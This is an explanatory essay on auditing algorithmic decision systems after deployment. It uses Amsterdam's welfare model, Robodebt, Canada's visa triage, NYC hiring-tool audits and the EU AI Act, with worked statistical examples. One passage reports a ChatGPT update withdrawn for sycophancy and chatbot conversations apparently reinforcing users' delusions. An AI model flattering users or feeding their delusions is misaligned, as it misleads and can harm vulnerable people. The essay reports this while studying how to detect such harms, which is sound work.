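A line in the minutes such as "The committee noted the rise in appeals" shows that the committee knew about the rise, but not that anyone acted on it. The auditor should look for a dated decision with a person's name attached, then find the matching entry in the change log. The auditor can also test whether the person in charge has power over the system. If the manager says they could switch the model off, the auditor can ask when anyone last did so and whether the contract allows it.

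### Following one error upward

A practical way to run the checks is to take one mistake that everyone now accepts was a mistake and follow it up through the organisation. At each level, the auditor asks what people knew, what they could have changed and what they did. Here is an invented case from the month the target began:

| Date | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | An investigator records a claimant as overpaid | The debt team |
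| 2 April | The office cuts the claimant's payments | The claimant |
| 5 April | The monthly report counts the case as a success | The manager |
| 9 July | The appeal panel overturns the finding | The claimant and the debt team |
| 30 July | The debt team returns the money | The claimant |

The office corrected this case, but the manager's figure for March still includes the claimant. News of the ruling went from the panel to the debt team and never reached the investigator or management. News of a single case can get lost because a clerk was on holiday, so the auditor should trace about ten cases. If the news stops at the same point in all ten, the organisation probably has no process for passing it further.

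The dates also show that detection took 98 days from the first harm, and correction took another 21. Detecting the wider pattern behind the case took ten months if nobody noticed the rise in wrong findings until the auditor matched the two databases the following January. At 50 extra wrong findings a month, that delay affected about 500 people.

An organisation can make its response look quicker than it was by recording the detection date late. That date should be the day the first employee understood the problem, even if managers took another six months to accept it.

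These averages also leave out mistakes that nobody detected. The panel overturns about 1,200 findings a year, and the reviewers estimated from a sample that another 360 wrong findings go unappealed. About 23% of the office's mistakes therefore have no detection date, and an average of the rest will make the office look better than it is.

A stopping rule can shorten the time between detecting a problem and acting on it, because people agree on the response before they have a result to defend. Before the target, the panel overturned about 50 findings a month. The office could promise to suspend flagging if the monthly number goes above 70. Chance alone would cause that in fewer than one month in a hundred, but if mistakes doubled, it would happen almost every month. Since the panel takes months to rule, the office would also need a faster check, such as a monthly review of randomly chosen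 files.

### Amsterdam stops its welfare model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, based on a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city's written aims were to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers.

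Amsterdam first ran its welfare fraud model on past applications and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The developers then reweighted the training cases, and most of the gap disappeared.

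In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations than before, and these were about as likely to find a problem as the old ones. In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city estimates it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

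Smart Check passes the first three checks. The city measured what happened, the results reached someone who could stop the project, and he stopped it. He may have done so partly because stopping was easy, since the model was still in a pilot and no other service depended on it.

The evidence of bias may not have been conclusive. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, and the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to +5 percentage points. But the project manager said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating, and the model had also missed its other aims. The city treated that as enough, without asking for proof of harm. This is sensible for a pilot, because requiring proof would keep a system running whenever there was too little data to provide it.

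Stopping wasn't the only reasonable response. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold, although this wouldn't necessarily have removed the bias.

Amsterdam does worse on the fourth check. It went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. It promised a report on human bias but had postponed it several times by June 2025. So nobody has shown whether applicants are better off without the model.

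The public record is also out of date. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for Smart Check, lists the model as out of use since September 2023. But it still says the model can judge applications better than staff, and it doesn't mention the pilot's results. An official in another city who relied on the entry could repeat the experiment.

The accounts differ on how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center article says that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports' technical account says that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. An auditor would have to settle this from the logs. If no caseworker screened the same applications as the model, the pilot can't show which would have done better.

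The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, had asked the city to drop the experiment in March 2022, 20 months before it did. The council argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city had removed age and some other variables after hearing from the council, but it went ahead. Because the council objected to the whole idea before the pilot began, the city's delay wasn't a late response to a known error. But the case does show that a city can consult people about the details of a system without letting them decide whether to have it.

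### Warnings that didn't stop a scheme

Australian officials received warnings about Robodebt for years while the scheme kept running. Robodebt compared benefit records with tax data. It spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, much as Michigan's MiDAS averaged quarterly wages, and demanded repayment if the person couldn't show that the result was wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

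| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging income this way would not be lawful without new legislation |
| July 2015 | The scheme begins |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member rules that averaging alone can't establish a debt, and the government doesn't appeal |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm drafts advice that the practice is unlawful, and the department leaves it as a draft |
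| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General gives similar advice |
| November 2019 | The government stops basing debts on averaging alone |

Nearly five years passed between the first legal warning and the end of the practice. The scheme fails the third check because people who could have acted had the information and didn't use it. The government had already counted on large savings from the scheme, which made it much more expensive to stop than a pilot in Amsterdam.

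The tribunal ruling is an example of a correction that helps one person without changing the system. By not appealing, the government accepted the result for that claimant and avoided a court decision that would have applied to everyone. An auditor should therefore ask for every ruling against the organisation and find out what it did about other people in the same position.

### When the official assessment leaves out the harm

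Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort visitor visa applications from abroad. The model can automatically find a routine applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse an application. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the official impact assessment of this system with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The assessment rates the overall impact as moderate (level 2 out of 4) and says there is "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms. Only nine of its 65 questions about risk ask for a written explanation.

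The applicants wrote mostly about refusals they didn't understand and about waiting. One person, who was expecting a baby in November and wanted their parents there, had seen one application refused and was afraid to risk another refusal. Others compared bank balances to guess how much money would be enough. The assessment describes the model as easy to interpret. That may be true for the department's analysts, but these applicants couldn't see its rules.

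The posts can't show that the model caused any of this, because people with problems are more likely to write, only about 5% of the 3,227 posts were about these visas, and delays have many other causes. The posts are better evidence of what the department should measure.

Waiting times by type of application would be a good start, since an overall average can hide longer waits for some applicants. Suppose 800 routine applicants used to wait 100 days and 200 complex ones waited 200 days, for an average of 120. If the model cuts the routine wait to 40 days and the complex wait rises to 300, the average falls to 92 days. The department could report an improvement even though the complex applicants wait 100 days longer.

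### Turning reports into evidence

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a systematic way to use such experiences. People report problems with a particular system, and whoever runs the scheme combines the reports over time to look for patterns. Certain patterns lead to action.

Many complaints desks only deal with complaints one by one. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that resulted from analysing those complaints together, although academics have found worrying trends in them.

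The American system for reporting side effects of vaccines, by contrast, compares the number of reports with the number normally expected. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination in individual patients, and later analysis of the reports showed that the extra risk was in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner.

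At the benefits office, the charity could collect reports of claimants falling behind with the rent while under investigation. It would also need the total number of investigations, since 30 reports from 500 investigations is ten times the rate of 30 from 5,000. It should record the date of each report and the claimant's group, to see whether reports rise after a new version of the model or come mainly from certain groups.

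Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If the charity tests each month's new reports at the usual 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing is wrong (1 − 0.95¹²). Sequential tests keep the overall risk of a false alarm fixed however often someone checks. Dai and colleagues discuss one that can identify groups that a system harms disproportionately.

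A bigger difficulty is that some people are much more likely to report problems than others. Suppose investigations leave 240 claimants born abroad and 60 other claimants behind with the rent. If 5% of those born abroad and 30% of the others report it, the charity receives 12 reports from the first group and 18 from the second. Claimants born abroad would then appear to have fewer problems, even though four times as many of them are behind with the rent.

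The charity can phone a random sample of claimants to estimate how often each group reports problems. If it can't, it can assume a limit on how much the reporting rates differ. For example, if one group files six times as many reports per investigation as another, and the charity is confident that the first group is at most twice as likely to report a problem, then the problem is at least three times as common in that group. The conclusion is only as reliable as the assumed limit, so the charity should publish the limit.

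Some harms also attract more attention than others. OpenAI quickly withdrew the sycophantic ChatGPT update after users posted so many examples, often funny and easy to reproduce, that the problem was hard to miss. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives whose delusions seemed to grow over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Those accounts led to magazine articles but to no comparably quick fix. Dai and colleagues suggest that it was harder to see on Reddit how many people had the same problem, though they accept that the delusions were also harder to fix than an update the company could reverse.

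What happens to reports depends partly on who collects them. The company that owns a system can change it, but can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. An outside group can publish them but can't change the system, and may run out of money. Mozilla collected reports from YouTube users in 2020 and 2021 and found that the recommendation algorithm was disproportionately responsible for videos they regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it changed anything as a result. FairFare, which collects pay data from rideshare drivers, had a clearer effect. Its figures helped drivers organise and influenced legislation.

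### Do required audits lead to correction?

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using certain automated hiring tools without a recent bias audit. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, as the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains. The auditor calculates a disparate impact ratio for each sex and race.

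The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer whose tool selects women half as often as men to publish that ratio and keep using the tool. Other discrimination law still applies. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, criticise this and point out that the ratios don't show who was offered a job. They are right about the law, though they sell broader audits.

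Few employers have published their audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. They found no central public collection. Some employers or auditors replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, so readers couldn't compare the two to see whether anything had improved.

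An employer that hasn't published an audit may still be complying with the law. As Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains, companies largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" a decision, for example by counting for more than any other criterion. An employer can say its recruiters give the score less weight than that, and an outsider can't easily check.

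The 96% that Galdón-Clavell gives as the share of audits above 0.80 is the share of individual ratios. The study behind it, which Gerchick and colleagues also cite, collected 386 ratios from 13 reports. The 15 or so low ratios could all come from one report, or every report could contain at least one.

Missing data can also hide a gap. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.90. Another 200 applicants didn't give their sex, and the tool selected 90 of them. If those 200 were half men and half women, and the tool selected 70 of the men and 20 of the women, the true rates are 54% and 40%, and the ratio falls to 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues conclude that many tools could fall below 0.80 once the missing people are considered. Including them could also narrow the gap, so this doesn't show that the tools do fall below 0.80.

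For tools that give scores, the auditor reports what share of each group scored above the median. But an employer may interview only the top tenth. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio between the two groups' rates is 1, even if 14% of men and 6% of women reach the top tenth.

### Auditing the enforcement

In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The city agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. One company may account for several of these, but even if only half are real, the agency missed most of them.

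The Comptroller's staff also phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. A low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance if most complaints get lost, and applicants may not know enough about the tool that rejected them to complain. Both problems undermine the agency's defence of its enforcement. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the agency said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources led it to rely mainly on complaints.

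The agency accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, train staff and consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why there are so few complaints, to look for violations nobody has complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Those refusals matter more than the count suggests, because the agency would be fixing its procedures without finding out what had gone wrong at particular companies. DLA Piper, and Timko and Schmidt, expect stricter enforcement. Both also advise employers on complying with the law, so they benefit if employers expect it too.

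Organisations can take a long time to carry out their promises. In a separate audit in 2023, the Comptroller criticised how New York City agencies govern their use of AI. By April 2026 the city had only partly followed the audit's recommendations, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). It had set up a steering committee and started assessing risks, but it still had no complete list of its AI tools and no formal process for the public to raise concerns. A new office for algorithmic accountability, which the law required by June 2026, had six budgeted positions but had made no further announcements by September.

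The Comptroller's follow-up is worth copying. At the benefits office, the auditor should put a return visit in the contract, perhaps a year after the report, and use it to count wrong findings again by the same method.

### The EU's monitoring duty

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act goes beyond an annual test by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. Organisations that use such a system must also monitor it and pass relevant information to the provider. Galdón-Clavell reports that a postponement agreed in May 2026 moved the deadline for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. There is therefore no evidence yet about how well these duties work.

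Under these rules, the benefits office's vendor would have to monitor its model, but it doesn't have the appeal panel's rulings. Unless the office sends them, the vendor could monitor diligently and keep confirming the 60% hit rate. The office's contract with the vendor should therefore require the office to share appeal results.

In its monitoring, the provider also has to assess only whether the system continues to comply with the Act, and correct it if it doesn't. This is narrower than finding out what happens to claimants, because a system could meet the Act's requirements and still wrongly accuse more people than the staff it replaced.

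### Are audits only a ritual?

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly check an organisation's own systems of control and pay less attention to the work itself. The organisation may keep the audit away from its real work, or change the work to make it easier to audit. Either way, the public gets reassurance without necessarily getting a better service.

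Much of the evidence from New York fits his description. An employer can pay for a calculation, post it on a page that few applicants will find, and never change how it hires. The city agency then checks the posted documents. If the agency adopts all its new procedures, the documents will probably improve, but nobody will know whether employers treat applicants more fairly.

The Comptroller's staff read the agency's procedures, but they found the failures by phoning the helpline and repeating the agency's reviews. The posted audits have also been useful despite their faults, because without them Gerchick and colleagues would have had nothing to analyse. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators pick a small share of audited systems at random and run them in full alongside the developers. An employer who knew this might happen would have a reason to make sure the data behind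 its audit were real.

Power's criticism is therefore strongest against audits that count documents and weaker against those that test what happens. But even a good audit can become a ritual if the follow-up checks only whether the organisation adopted the recommendations. Suppose the benefits office adopts nine out of ten, including a new complaints form and a training course, and the appeal panel still overturns 100 findings a month. Counting recommendations would give a success rate of 90%, even though the number of overturned findings shows that nothing has improved for claimants.
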